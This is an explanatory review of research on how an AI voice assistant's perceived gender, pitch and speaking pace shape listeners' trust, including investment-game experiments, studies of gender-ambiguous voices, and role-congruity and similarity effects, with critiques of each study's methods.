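# Voice Gender, Pitch and Speaking Speed as Biases in Trust in AI Voice Assistants, and When Evidence of Reliability Outweighs Them

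## What does it mean for a voice to bias trust?

A voice assistant is software that answers questions or carries out tasks through speech. Examples include Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and newer AI agents that hold whole phone conversations. A voice bias is a difference in trust caused by how a voice sounds when the words and the quality of the advice are the same. Suppose a navigation assistant tells drivers that the motorway ahead is jammed and that the coast road will save them twenty minutes. Half of the drivers hear this in a low male voice and half in a higher female one, with the same wording and traffic data. If more drivers turn off for one voice than for the other, that difference is a voice bias.

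This definition does not settle which drivers chose well. Those who ignored the assistant lost twenty minutes if it is usually right, while those who followed it did if it is usually wrong. The effect of a voice is also hard to test, because two people reading the same sentence differ in accent, age and much else. To isolate one feature, researchers edit a single recording, ask one speaker to perform two styles, or use synthetic speech.

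Designers of synthetic speech can choose even a voice's gender, meaning whether listeners hear it as male, female or ambiguous. The large companies made that choice openly, as Seymour, Zhan and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants*. When asked about its gender, Alexa replies that it is "female in character", and a Google engineer described the company's assistant as "a young woman from Colorado".

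### Pitch, pace and voice quality

Air from the lungs makes the vocal folds in the larynx vibrate. The rate of vibration is called the fundamental frequency, or F0, and listeners hear it as pitch. It is measured in hertz, or vibrations per second. Men's vocal folds are longer and thicker than women's and vibrate more slowly. *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?* (Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann, 2025), a systematic review of 24 studies, gives the average speaking pitch as 100 to 120 hertz for men, 200 to 240 for women and about 300 for children.

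The same increase in hertz sounds larger in a low voice than in a high one. Adding 20 hertz raises a voice at 100 hertz by about three semitones (the steps between neighbouring piano keys), but a voice at 200 hertz by fewer than two. An experimenter who raises male and female voices by the same number of hertz therefore makes a larger audible change to the male voices.

Pitch is a strong cue to a speaker's sex, but it also varies within one person's speech. Knight, Lavan and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of perceived vocal traits on trusting behaviours in an economic game*, recorded a man saying short phrases such as "Get ready, it's me", first neutrally and then cheerfully. His average pitch rose from 117 to 160 hertz, more than five semitones. Listeners also use resonance and breathiness to tell men from women, so a finding about female voices does not necessarily apply to high-pitched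 voices.

Pace has two easily confused measures. Speech rate is syllables per second including pauses, while articulation rate excludes them. Someone who says 40 syllables in ten seconds, including two seconds of silence, has a speech rate of 4 and an articulation rate of 5. English is typically spoken at about 4 to 6 syllables per second. In *The irrepressible influence of vocal stereotypes on trust*, Torre, White and colleagues (2023) recorded twelve young British women reading sentences aloud. The average articulation rate for each of the four accents was an unhurried 3.8 to 4.2 syllables per second.

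Whether speech counts as fast or slow depends on the language. In one Japanese experiment that Maltezou-Papastylianou and her co-authors review, the slow version ran at 330 syllables per minute, or 5.5 per second, which would be brisk in English. Pace is also partly a personal trait. Bradlow, Kim and Blasingame (2017), in *Language-independent talker-specificity in first-language and second-language speech production*, measured 86 bilinguals and found that those who spoke faster in their first language also tended to speak faster in their second. A person's tempo therefore carries some information about who is talking, while a synthetic voice's tempo is a setting.

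Voices with the same pitch, loudness and pace can still differ in voice quality, such as how breathy, rough, creaky or hoarse they sound. Measures of voice quality include the ratio of clear tone to noise (the harmonics-to-noise ratio) and tiny irregularities from one vibration to the next, called jitter when they affect pitch and shimmer when they affect loudness.

Listeners can begin to judge a voice before the speaker has finished saying "hello", which takes less than half a second. Impressions of dominance can form within 25 milliseconds, according to research summarised by Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues, while impressions of trustworthiness firm up gradually between 25 and 800 milliseconds.

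### Why anyone would judge a machine by its voice

In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University proposed that people apply to computers the social rules they use with one another, rather than judging them only on their output. People do this automatically, without believing that the computer is a person, according to this account, which is called "computers are social actors". Their explanation was evolutionary. For nearly all of human history, only living creatures, and mostly other humans, behaved in richly social ways, so people developed quick reactions to such behaviour and never needed a separate set for machines.

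The classic evidence is an experiment on politeness. Participants took a lesson and a test on a desktop computer, which then displayed praise for its own teaching. Some rated the computer's performance on that same machine, and others on an identical one in another room. Those who used the same machine gave higher ratings, averaging 5.6 against 4.5, much as people are kinder when a teacher asks them in person how a lesson went. Each group had only ten people. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 participants, and the politeness effect disappeared, with both groups averaging 5.7.

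Heyselaar suspects that the idea holds only while a technology is new. If so, voice biases towards assistants might fade as talking machines become ordinary. The replication doesn't show whether they will, because it used only text, as the original did. Heyselaar also concedes that participants may have been polite to both computers because they assumed the two shared data through the cloud.

Nass's group reported in 1997 that people showed gender bias towards a computer tutor with a voice. In *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor*, Jones and Zellou ran a modern version of the study with an app and commercial synthetic voices, and found that accent changed social responses but gender did not. People still reacted socially to a machine, but to a different feature of it. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts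 that the social-actors idea will apply to chatbots and large language models, because they are still emerging and give richer social cues than desktop computers do. This is reasonable, but given Heyselaar's result, it needs testing for each kind of machine.

Many experiments that bear on AI voices use recordings of people. Torre's team, for example, used recordings of women as the voice of a game partner that was actually a program. Applying these results to a synthetic assistant assumes that listeners treat recorded human voices and synthetic voices alike.

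### What pitch and pace might signal

There are two theories in phonetics about why these features carry meaning for listeners. The linguist John Ohala's frequency code is based on the observation that bigger bodies tend to have bigger larynxes, which produce lower sounds. Listeners therefore associate a low voice with size, dominance and aggression, and a high one with smallness, friendliness and cooperation.

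Torre and colleagues think it sensible to assume by default that higher voices earn more trust, at least for female speakers. But the theory concerns what pitch suggests about a speaker, and people want different things from different speakers. Someone choosing a partner to share money with may look for friendliness, while someone listening to a political candidate may prefer a voice with authority. The 2025 review gives this explanation for the preference for lower pitch in some studies of public speaking.

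According to the linguist Carlos Gussenhoven's effort code, speakers who put more effort into articulation produce clearer sounds and wider movements of pitch, and listeners infer that they consider the message important. Researchers disagree about how this applies to pace. Maltezou-Papastylianou and her co-authors treat fast speech as more effortful and link it to competence and credibility. Torre's team treats slow speech as more effortful, because a person who articulates carefully gives up efficiency to help the listener, which signals cooperation.

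Because both readings are plausible, the effort code can explain a preference for either fast or slow speech but predicts neither. So far, it works better for interpreting results after the fact. Both codes also rest on facts about the speaker's body, which a synthetic voice does not have. If the codes work for assistants at all, it is because listeners apply habits from human speech to software.

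### Ratings, reliance and persuasion

Researchers use "trust" for several outcomes, often without saying which they mean. Only six of the 24 studies in the 2025 review gave a clear and explicit definition of trust.

Most studies collect trust ratings, in which a listener hears a voice and marks how trustworthy it sounds, usually on a scale of five to nine points. Reliance means acting on the speaker's advice or handing over something of value. Persuasion is a change in what the listener believes, prefers or decides to buy after hearing a message. The drivers from the opening example could show any of these without the others. One might give the voice a low rating but take the coast road anyway because the detour is little trouble. Another might be fully persuaded that the motorway is jammed but stay on it because they are in no hurry.

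Ratings may not predict behaviour, for several reasons. Listeners risk nothing by rating a voice, and the question draws their attention to the voice, which someone following its directions may barely notice. A single rating captures a first impression and can't show whether that impression lasts once the listener has dealt with the speaker. Torre's team also point to the attitude-behaviour problem in social psychology, where several studies in 1960s America found that people's racial prejudice didn't match how they behaved towards members of other ethnic groups.

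Listeners in a pilot study rated the man with the neutral and cheerful voices 4.73 out of 7 for trustworthiness when he sounded cheerful and 3.58 when he sounded neutral. They had heard many speakers in both styles, and that comparison might have caused the gap, so Knight and colleagues ran a second pilot in which each person heard only one voice in one style. The gap barely shrank, with ratings of 5.29 and 4.17. But when new participants had to entrust money to one voice or the other, they sent similar sums, so anyone choosing an assistant's voice from the ratings alone would have wrongly expected an effect on behaviour. A difference of about one point may be too small to change how much people send, as Knight's team acknowledge, and a more extreme pair of voices might have had an effect.

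### The investment game

Participants entrusted money to a partner in an investment game, an experiment that economists devised to measure trust. At the start of each round, a player receives a sum and decides how much of it to send to the partner. The experimenter triples that amount, and the partner then decides how much to give back.

Suppose the player starts with 10 units and sends 5, which is tripled, so the partner receives 15. Returns are given as percentages of the 5 sent, not of the 15 received. A partner who returns 150% gives back 7.5 and keeps 7.5, so the player finishes with 12.5. A partner who returns 30% gives back 1.5, so the player finishes with 6.5, less than they started with. The amount sent measures trust because the player sends it before knowing how much will come back.

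In the voice experiments, the partner is a program with a fixed pattern of returns. Knight's "generous" partner returned 120, 150, 180, 210 or 240% of the investment with equal probability, an average of 180%. The "mean" partner returned 0, 30, 60, 90 or 120%, an average of 60%. A player who cared only about money and knew which partner was which would send everything to the first and the minimum to the second, whatever the voice. Players heard the voice before each of 20 rounds and saw the return afterwards, so researchers can measure how much the voice still matters as players gain experience.

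One weakness of this method is that the sum sent also depends on a player's appetite for risk, and a cautious person will send little to anyone. Torre's team dealt with this by having every player meet four partners with four different accents, so they could compare how the same person treated each one. Knight's team assigned each player a single voice, so differences between people add noise. Another weakness is that the stakes are low. Torre's players handled a notional £8 per round, and Knight's could earn a bonus of at most £1.20.

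The money may also reflect a different kind of trust from the kind a navigation assistant needs. Returning it shows goodwill, whereas a navigation assistant mainly has to be correct. A kind-sounding voice could plausibly increase trust in a speaker's goodwill without increasing trust in its accuracy.

### Seeing for oneself and reading a score

A reliability cue is any evidence of how well a speaker performs. One kind is observed behaviour, which is what the listener has seen the speaker do over repeated rounds or tasks, such as the returns in an investment game. A driver who has followed the same assistant on twenty trips also has this kind of evidence. Another kind is a displayed track record, which is a stated accuracy figure, rating or success rate that the listener has not experienced. For example, someone who has just installed the assistant may see an on-screen statement that its traffic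 warnings were right 94% of the time.

Observed behaviour and displayed reliability figures differ in ways that could change how well each offsets a voice's effect on trust. Evidence from observed behaviour builds up slowly and is noisy at first. In Knight's game, either kind of partner could return 120%, so a player who saw that return learned nothing about which kind they had. But listeners experience the gains and losses themselves, so they don't have to take anyone's word for them. A displayed figure is available before the first piece of advice and can summarise thousands of cases, more than any one user will see. It works only if the listener notices it, understands it and believes whoever supplied it, which for an assistant is often the company that also chose the voice.

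## Are female or male assistant voices trusted more?

Neither female nor male assistant voices are consistently trusted more. Listeners trusted the female voice slightly more in some experiments and the male voice slightly more in others, and several found no clear difference. Yet companies have mostly given their assistants female voices, on the grounds that customers prefer and trust them.

### The claim that customers prefer female voices

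Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022), in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants*, cite a 2019 estimate that around 70% of voice assistants offered only a female voice. Microsoft, the maker of the assistant Cortana, was unusually direct about its reasons. A spokeswoman said in 2017 that a female voice was "the stronger choice" for a helpful and trustworthy assistant, according to Blakemore (2024), in *Why do so many virtual assistants have female voices?*

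There is some evidence that people prefer female assistant voices. *U.S. Consumers Do Express a Preference for Female Gendered Voice Assistants*, an article on the industry website Voicebot, describes a survey of American consumers in which women rated synthetic female voices 11.9% higher than similar male ones, and men rated them 14.3% higher. Ratings depended far more on whether the voice was human. The human male voice averaged 3.90, almost 85% higher than its synthetic counterpart at 2.12.

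People can like a voice without trusting it. Someone may enjoy hearing an assistant read out the weather but doubt its advice about chest pain. In a 2020 survey that Blakemore mentions, most men and most women wanted a female voice on their smart speaker, yet local accents played a significant part in a voice's credibility, whatever its gender. Habit may explain some of the preference for female voices, since the assistants Americans knew best had them by default.

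Other evidence casts doubt on whether the preference is general. UXmatters' *The Sound of Silence* (2018) reports that Siri then had a male voice by default on British, French, Dutch and Arabic iPhones, and that German BMW drivers had complained about taking directions from a woman. These are anecdotes and company decisions rather than measurements, but survey results are mixed too. *Hearing Ambiguity* (De Cet, Seaborn and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,010 people in which men favoured a masculine voice, women favoured a feminine one, and many people had no preference. In *Nonbinary Voices for Digital Assistants* (2024), 318 participants found the male voice more likeable than the female one.

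The preference for female voices may come from research on human speech. According to *Do Men Have No Need for "Feminist" Artificial Intelligence?*, studies of natural speech often find this preference, but findings for synthetic speech are inconsistent. Some companies now let customers choose the voice. ChatGPT, for example, offers several voices with fairly neutral names such as Ember, Sol and Juniper, as TechRadar's *Why are so many AI assistants female by default* notes.

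### Trust ratings and intentions to rely

Tolmeijer, Wahdatehagh and Bernstein (2021), in *Female by Default?*, measured trust directly. Their 234 participants booked a flight or took a financial survey with an assistant that had a male, female or gender-ambiguous voice, and the male and female voices came in low and high versions. Participants more often described female voices as "delicate" and "empathetic" and male voices as "dominant", but their trust in the voices did not differ significantly. This suggests that people can hold gender stereotypes about an assistant without large differences in how much they say they trust it, though an experiment of this size could miss a small effect.

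In *Do People Trust Female more than Male as a Voice Assistant?*, Deng, Zhang and Guo (2024) randomly assigned 120 people to hear health information from a male or a female voice. Listeners found the female voice more human-like, which in turn made the information seem more credible. This indirect effect doesn't establish that the female voice was more credible overall, because gender could also lower credibility in some other way. The study also measured how people rated the information, rather than whether they relied on it.

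Kylie Goodman and Christopher Mayhorn, psychologists at North Carolina State University, ran two experiments on assistants that give medical guidance and got different results. In the first, published in 2023, they varied the gender and pitch of the assistant's voice as it gave advice about medication. Participants considered the female voice more benevolent and trusted it more. Blakemore links this to a common social bias, the "women-are-wonderful effect".

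Goodman therefore expected people to trust female voices more again in a larger test, but they did not. The test was for a doctoral dissertation that Mayhorn supervised, *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust* (2024). The 150 participants, about half of them aged 18 to 30 and the rest 65 or over, read 24 descriptions of a patient's symptoms, each with three possible diagnoses. An assistant then picked one, such as meningitis, and recommended immediate medical care, an appointment or self-care. Each participant heard four voices, with six cases per voice, and all four gave guidance of equivalent quality.

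After every recommendation, participants marked how likely they would be to follow it, on a scale from 1 to 7. After each set of six, they rated their trust in that assistant on a twelve-item questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5. These are the averages, adjusted for how much each person tends to trust machines in general:

| Voice | Trust (1–5) | Intention to rely (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Younger male | 3.29 | 5.92 |
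| Older female | 3.24 | 5.79 |
| Younger female | 3.19 | 5.73 |
| Older male | 3.18 | 5.66 |

The four voices ranked in the same order on trust and intended reliance. The younger male voice scored significantly higher than the younger female and older male voices on trust, and higher than all three others on intended reliance. But the choice of voice explained only about 2% of the variation in each measure. The male voice scored higher in the younger-sounding pair and the female voice in the older-sounding pair, so averaged over both ages, the male voices were ahead by just 0.02 points for trust and 0.03 for intended reliance.

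The two measures agreed less well when Goodman compared groups of listeners. Older and younger participants gave similar trust ratings (3.25 and 3.16, not a significant difference), but older participants were much more willing to follow the advice, averaging 6.07 against 5.40. That gap is more than twice the largest gap between any two voices.

Intended reliance is also weaker evidence than actual reliance, because participants only imagined what they would do with someone else's symptoms, and none of them had to pay for a doctor's appointment or go without one.

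### A bias that cost money

*AI Gender Bias* (Bhutia, October 2026) describes a University of Limerick study in which 189 people worked in a virtual-reality office with a text chatbot, a desk robot and human-like AI agents that looked male or female. They then divided a sum of money between themselves and the assistants. Participants gave the male-looking agent 10.25% more than the female-looking one, although both used the same technology.

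Participants also said that they didn't care about an assistant's gender and preferred AI that was clearly not human, but they paid the human-like and male-looking agents more. This is a good reason not to dismiss gender bias just because people deny it or ratings show little sign of it.

This isn't evidence of a voice bias, however, because the researchers conveyed gender through appearance. Unlike the sums sent in an investment game, the payments also didn't measure trust, because participants were rewarding work the assistants had already done. Someone could trust two assistants equally and still think one deserved more.

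### One man and one woman

Goodman made four assistants from only two of Amazon's synthetic voices, Matthew for both male assistants and Ruth for both female ones. To make the older versions, Goodman lowered the pitch, slowed the speech and added a slight wobble. To make the younger versions, Goodman raised the pitch slightly.

Comparing only one male voice with one female voice is a common weakness in research on voice gender. Matthew and Ruth differ in clarity, warmth, intonation and other qualities as well as gender. If listeners trust Matthew more, any of these differences could be the reason. Recruiting more listeners gives a more precise estimate of the gap between Matthew and Ruth, but doesn't show whether men's and women's voices differ in general. Similarly, measuring one man and one woman a thousand times would not reveal the average difference in height between the sexes.

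Voices in the same gender category can still differ widely in how trustworthy people find them. De Cet and colleagues asked 222 people in the UK to rate six synthetic voices that listeners in earlier tests had judged gender-ambiguous. Each voice spoke the same short introduction as a robot tour guide. Average trustworthiness ratings ranged from 3.72 to 5.34 on a scale from 0 to 6, and the choice of voice explained about 21% of the variation.

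The most trusted of the six, Fable, was the only one with a British accent, which may have appealed to British listeners. But accent can't explain all the differences, because two voices with American accents also differed significantly, averaging 4.47 and 4.10. Relative to the length of the scale, that difference was more than twice as large as the gap between Goodman's younger male and younger female voices. A significant difference between one male and one female voice is weak evidence about gender, because two voices of the same kind can differ by more.

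The results may conflict because people trust whichever voice sounds more human. Deng's listeners found the female voice more human-like, and this raised its credibility. In Goodman's experiment, where the younger male voice ranked first, seven people described that voice as human-like in optional comments, compared with one for the younger female voice and none for either older voice. Among De Cet's voices, Fable was both the most human-like and the most trusted, and another voice ranked last on both measures. This pattern is only suggestive, because few of Goodman's participants commented on any one quality, and people who like a voice may rate it highly on everything.

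A better test would use many male and female voices, matched as closely as possible for accent and naturalness, and check whether the gap holds across them. Without such a test, it is hard to tell whether the two North Carolina experiments conflict because of the change of task, the particular voices or chance.

### Voices designed to be ambiguous

Mooshammer and Etzrodt instead made a male, a female and a gender-ambiguous voice from a single synthetic German voice, so that all three had the same pronunciation and rhythm. They changed its pitch and its formants, the frequencies that the throat and mouth amplify when someone speaks a vowel. Men usually have longer vocal tracts than women, so their formants are lower, by a factor of about 1.15 to 1.2. An ambiguous voice needs formants between the typical male and female values and a pitch of roughly 145 to 165 hertz, where listeners find gender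 hard to judge. The researchers tested many variants on listeners and used the results to choose the final three.

Designers have also created gender-ambiguous voices in other ways. Tolmeijer's team lowered a Google voice by three semitones, and listeners rated the result 58% male and 42% female. Danielescu and colleagues blended masculine and feminine speech and consulted non-binary and transgender people about the result. Apple recorded a member of the LGBTQ+ community for its gender-neutral Siri voice. Pitch alone doesn't determine whether a voice sounds ambiguous. One of the ambiguous voices in De Cet's experiment averaged 248 hertz, which is high even for a woman.

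People often hear a voice designed to be gender-ambiguous as male or female. Mooshammer and Etzrodt played one of three voices to each of 343 German-speaking participants. They introduced the voice as Kim, a name that both men and women have in Germany, and it presented a fact about aeroplanes, love or penguins. Listeners then rated its gender from 1 (male) to 5 (female). The ambiguous voice averaged 2.82, close to the midpoint, but only 20% of those who heard it chose the midpoint, while 46% leaned towards male and 34% towards female. The 20% may overstate how many heard the voice as ambiguous, because the midpoint was also the option for people who could not judge.

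Most listeners who heard a gender were not very sure of it. More than half of all listeners chose "rather male" or "rather female", and only a quarter chose either end of the scale, compared with about 90% for the clearly male and female voices. Q, a well-known voice designed to be genderless, divided listeners similarly. About half of 4,500 people rated it as ambiguous, and the rest split evenly between male and female.

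Images can also affect which gender people hear in a voice. *New study! How visuals shape the way we perceive voice assistant gender* (2025) describes an experiment with Quinn, Siri's gender-neutral voice. People tended to hear Quinn as female, especially when they saw a portrait of a woman at the same time. An assistant's picture, and perhaps its name, can therefore make a gender-neutral voice seem less neutral.

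Researchers disagree about whether people trust gender-ambiguous voices less. Tolmeijer's team found no significant difference from male and female voices and saw commercial potential in ambiguous ones. But *Trust in gendered voice assistants* (2025) describes an experiment with 343 people in which the ambiguous voice scored lower on several aspects of trust. Listeners who assigned it a gender did not necessarily respond to it as they would to a clearly male or female voice. Neither the male nor the female voice was trusted more overall. People considered the male voice particularly secure and the female voice more competent, contrary to the usual stereotypes of capable men and warm women. Participants also reported how willing they were to adopt the assistant, but this again measured intention rather than action.

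*Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency* (2024) provides more evidence of a penalty. In its five preregistered studies, with 3,684 participants in total, people rated products less favourably when a narrator with an ambiguous voice described them. (Researchers preregister a study by recording their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out only the favourable results.) The studies measured opinions of products, not trust in an assistant, but the sample was far larger than Tolmeijer's. Some penalty seems likely, though De Cet's results suggest that it would vary a great deal between ambiguous voices.

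The penalty for ambiguous voices may shrink as more people hear them, since the product studies traced it mainly to unfamiliarity. The 2025 trust results can't show whether this has begun, because the data may be too old. The design and number of participants match those of Mooshammer and Etzrodt's experiment. If the data are the same, they date from May and June 2020, before Apple added an ambiguous voice to Siri.

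## How do the task and the listener's own gender change the answer?

A small average difference in trust between male and female voices can hide larger differences that cancel out. Suppose men trust a male voice one point more than a female one, and women do the reverse. A study with equal numbers of men and women would find no average difference, although every listener was biased. The same could happen if people trust female voices more on some tasks and male voices more on others.

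### Fitting the task or resembling the listener

Role congruity is the match between a speaker's perceived gender and the gender stereotypically linked to the task. The psychologists Alice Eagly and Steven Karau proposed role congruity theory in 2002 to explain prejudice against women leaders. People stereotypically expect women to be caring, and both men and leaders to be assertive, so a woman in charge seems to fit the role badly. *Finding the Right Voice* (Zhang, Yang and Robert, 2023) applies this idea to talking machines. If it holds for them, listeners should trust a female voice more when it helps or comforts and a male voice more when it gives orders or expert judgements.

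The second explanation is similarity-attraction theory, which holds that people are drawn to those who share their characteristics, such as gender, attitudes or personality. If so, listeners should trust voices of their own gender more, whatever the task.

Role congruity and similarity make different predictions only when the task is stereotypically associated with the gender opposite to the listener's. When a woman asks an assistant about a faulty gearbox, role congruity predicts more trust in a male voice, while similarity predicts more trust in a female one. When a man asks how to soothe a crying baby, role congruity predicts more trust in a female voice, and similarity in a male one. If the woman asks about the baby or the man about the gearbox, both explanations predict more trust in the same voice, so the result can't show which is right.

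People seem to hold the expectations that role congruity requires. Pinelli, Sarda and Bry found in *How Can I Help You?* that people thought a conversational agent should be more masculine in stereotypically male situations and more feminine in stereotypically female ones. However, people can think an agent suits a task without trusting it more.

The early evidence that voices trigger such stereotypes came from a small experiment by Nass, Moon and Green (1997), in which 40 people used computers whose voices were the only sign of gender. All three stereotypes they tested appeared. For example, people gave more weight to evaluations from a male-voiced computer. Jones and Zellou found no gender bias in their modern version of the experiment, so the case for role congruity depends on newer work.

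### Feminine assistants on feminine and masculine tasks

In *Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine AI*, Videira and DeAndrea (2026) asked people to rate the credibility of female and male assistants that performed a stereotypically feminine or masculine task. The credibility measure combined competence, trustworthiness and goodwill. Participants showed no overall preference for female assistants. They rated assistants they perceived as very feminine the most credible on feminine tasks and the least credible on masculine ones. The task did not affect how credible they found assistants they perceived as masculine.

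This is good evidence that the task matters, but not necessarily of a voice bias. The abstract describes assistants that "appeared female or male" and doesn't mention voices. A name or picture can also make an assistant seem female.

The result also depends on how feminine each participant thought the assistant was, which the researchers could not assign at random and which the task may affect. Mooshammer and Etzrodt found that the gender people associated with a topic was related to the gender they heard in the voice presenting it. People who still find an assistant very feminine when it does a masculine job may therefore differ from other participants, perhaps by paying more attention to gender.

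An earlier experiment did vary the voice. In *The Voice Makes the Car*, Lee, Ratan and Park (2019) showed 158 American students a simulated ride of just over five minutes in a self-driving car. The car spoke in one of two synthetic Amazon voices, Joanna (female) or Matthew (male). In one script it reported the speed limit, weather and traffic signals, and in the other it joked, talked about itself and acknowledged the passenger's worries. The researchers expected the informative script to suit the male voice and the sociable one the female voice.

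Students thought the car would be easier to use when voice and script matched in this way. The match affected how useful they thought the car would be only indirectly, because those who expected it to be easy to use also expected it to be useful. The match had no significant indirect effect on whether they intended to use such a car. The researchers did not measure trust, and someone can find a car easy to use without believing that it will brake in time.

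Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Research on the Impact of an AI Voice Assistant's Gender and Self-Disclosure Strategies*, played a simulated hospital follow-up call to 385 Chinese women who had given birth in the previous two years. A synthetic male or female voice asked about their health and their treatment in hospital, and the women answered briefly after each part. On 7-point scales, they rated the female voice warmer (5.78 against 5.49) and slightly more competent (5.90 against 5.77).

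These ratings are only indirect evidence about trust. In the stereotype model the study used, warmth includes seeming friendly, helpful and trustworthy, but the study did not measure trust separately. Disclosing private information to the assistant would be a form of reliance, and the voice's gender had no significant direct effect on how willing the women said they were to do that.

The study also can't separate role congruity from similarity. All the listeners were women and people tend to see postnatal care as women's work, so both explanations predict an advantage for the female voice. Sun's team suggest both, noting that women with experience of childbirth may consider other women more competent and that people may prefer female robots in healthcare.

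In medicine, it isn't clear which gender fits the stereotype. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which people were more inclined to trust medical advice from male virtual doctors than from female ones. This may be consistent with a preference for female voices in follow-up calls, if people associate caring with women and medical authority with men. But researchers can make role congruity fit almost any result if they choose the relevant stereotype after seeing the data. The theory is easier to test if they ask participants in advance which gender they associate with the task.

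### Thinking a car is reliable and feeling close to it

The voice of a self-driving car can also fit either stereotype, depending on what role people think the car has. Zhang and colleagues (2023) planned an experiment in which drivers would use a slider to show whether they saw the car as a "driving assistant" or a "driving supervisor". A female voice would count as matching the assistant role, and a male voice the supervisor role. For a woman, a female voice would therefore match both her gender and the car's role if she saw the car as an assistant, but only her gender if she saw it as a supervisor.

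In *Voice Similarity and its Impact on Cognitive and Affective Trust in Automated Vehicles* (2025), the same researchers showed more than 300 American drivers six short videos of a self-driving car whose voice explained what it was doing. After each video, the drivers rated their cognitive trust, which is the belief that the car is smart and reliable, and their affective trust, which is an emotional bond with it. A passenger who felt fond of a car's voice but still watched the road nervously would have high affective trust and low cognitive trust.

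Drivers reported more of both kinds of trust when the voice matched both their gender and traditional gender roles, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Sound familiar?* (2025). A voice that matched their gender but not the expected role mainly increased affective trust. A match in age also mainly affected the emotional bond.

Similarity and role congruity may therefore work together. Hearing a voice of their own gender seems to make people feel closer to the car, but they become more confident in its driving mainly when the voice also suits the role they expect. Cognitive trust is probably more important for safety, because a driver deciding whether to take the wheel needs to know whether the car can handle the road ahead. However, nobody in this study had to make that decision.

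If the drivers chose the car's role themselves, as in the 2023 plan, another possible explanation is that people who see a car as a supervisor already think it more capable than people who see it as an assistant do. A stronger test would describe the car as a supervisor to a randomly chosen half of the drivers and as an assistant to the rest. It could also show the car making mistakes, since the planned videos showed it responding appropriately every time and gave drivers no reason to doubt it.

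### Matching gender and matching personality

Similarity is easier to study on its own when the task has no obvious gender. *Match or Mismatch?* (Reinkemeier and Gnewuch, 2022) used an assistant that sold books. The 380 participants listened to a conversation of about two minutes and imagined being the customer, who chose a book cover, a payment method and a delivery option. The assistant had one of two synthetic German voices, Hans or Vicki. Each voice had an extraverted version (faster, higher and louder) and an introverted version (slower, lower and quieter). The script was the same for all four.

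Participants then rated the assistant's integrity (whether it seemed honest), competence and benevolence (whether it seemed to act in their interest). They also rated how extraverted they and the assistant were, and the researchers used the two sets of answers to decide whether their personalities matched. These are the average trust ratings on a 7-point scale:

| Trust in the assistant's | Gender differs | Gender matches | Personality differs | Personality matches |
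|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 4.65 | 4.75 | 4.38 | 5.02 |
| Competence | 5.22 | 5.40 | 5.04 | 5.56 |
| Benevolence | 4.78 | 4.95 | 4.56 | 5.16 |

Matching the assistant's gender to the listener's made no significant difference, but matching its personality was associated with an increase of more than half a point on each measure. This suggests people care more about whether an assistant's manner resembles their own than whether its gender does. Goodman likewise found that, with medical advice, feeling similar to the assistant predicted trust but sharing its gender and age did not.

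The personality result may exaggerate the benefit of similarity, because a match depended partly on how each listener perceived the assistant. Listeners who liked it might have been more likely both to trust it and to describe it as similar to themselves. The questions about extraversion also used flattering words such as "cheerful" and "enthusiastic". A company that measured customers' personalities and gave each one a matching voice might not get the same increase.

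In a follow-up analysis, Reinkemeier and Gnewuch looked at the two voices separately. Listeners whose gender matched the assistant's had more trust in the female assistant's benevolence and slightly less in the male assistant's, though the second difference was not significant. The researchers suggest that people have come to expect assistants to be female.

A simpler explanation is that women generally trusted the assistant's benevolence more than men did, whichever voice they heard. The listeners whose gender matched the voice were women for Vicki and men for Hans, so matching would appear to help Vicki and harm Hans. The researchers did find that men trusted the assistant's benevolence less overall. The follow-up result is therefore weak evidence that women trust female voices because those voices resemble their own.

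Comparing how listeners of one gender respond to both voices is more informative. Lee, Park and Kim (2024) did this in *Gender and task effects of human–machine communication* with 172 Koreans who used Siri on their own iPhones. On average, the voice's gender made no significant difference to trust. But men tended to trust the male voice more than the female one on two aspects of trust, while women did not prefer the female voice. Hearing a voice of their own gender may therefore matter more to men than to women. The evidence is thin because the researchers made this comparison after the main analysis, and each of their four groups had only about 43 people before being split by gender.

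Men may also be more likely to think a male voice resembles them. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (Hackney, Zangari and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with 388 people that participants tended to think the first artificial voice they heard had a personality like their own. This was mainly true of men, especially when the voice was male. If people trust assistants that seem to share their personality, this could explain why the Korean men preferred the male Siri. But the experiment studied perceived similarity rather than trust, so the link remains a guess.

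Results from American students are less clear. In *Gender and accent stereotypes in communication with an intelligent virtual assistant*, Piercy, Montgomery-Vestecka and Lee (2025) gave 270 students a male or female Siri with an American or Indian accent. Siri's gender alone had little effect, and matching it to the student's gender had mixed effects that varied with the accent.

### Are only female assistants judged by their task?

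Videira and DeAndrea's results suggest that people judge feminine assistants, but not masculine ones, by whether they suit the task. This would fit the origins of role congruity theory, which was developed to explain prejudice against women. The table compares the theory's predictions with the results for each combination of task and gender.

| | Female assistant | Male assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically feminine task or role | Prediction: more trust. Videira and DeAndrea: highest credibility if very feminine. *The Voice Makes the Car*: easier to use. Zhang and colleagues: more cognitive and affective trust if the listener's gender also matched. Sun and colleagues: warmer and slightly more competent. | Prediction: less trust. Videira and DeAndrea: no dependence on task. *The Voice Makes the Car*: harder to use. Zhang and colleagues: mainly more affective trust if the listener's gender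 matched. Sun and colleagues: less warm and slightly less competent. |
| Stereotypically masculine task or role | Prediction: less trust. Videira and DeAndrea: lowest credibility if very feminine. *The Voice Makes the Car*: harder to use. Zhang and colleagues: mainly more affective trust if the listener's gender matched. | Prediction: more trust. Videira and DeAndrea: no dependence on task. *The Voice Makes the Car*: easier to use. Zhang and colleagues: more cognitive and affective trust if the listener's gender also matched. |

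Most of these studies can't confirm the asymmetry. The two car studies grouped both fitting combinations and compared them with the non-fitting ones, so their results could come from the female voice alone, the male voice alone or both. Sun's team used only a feminine task, so they could not tell how either voice would have done on a masculine one.

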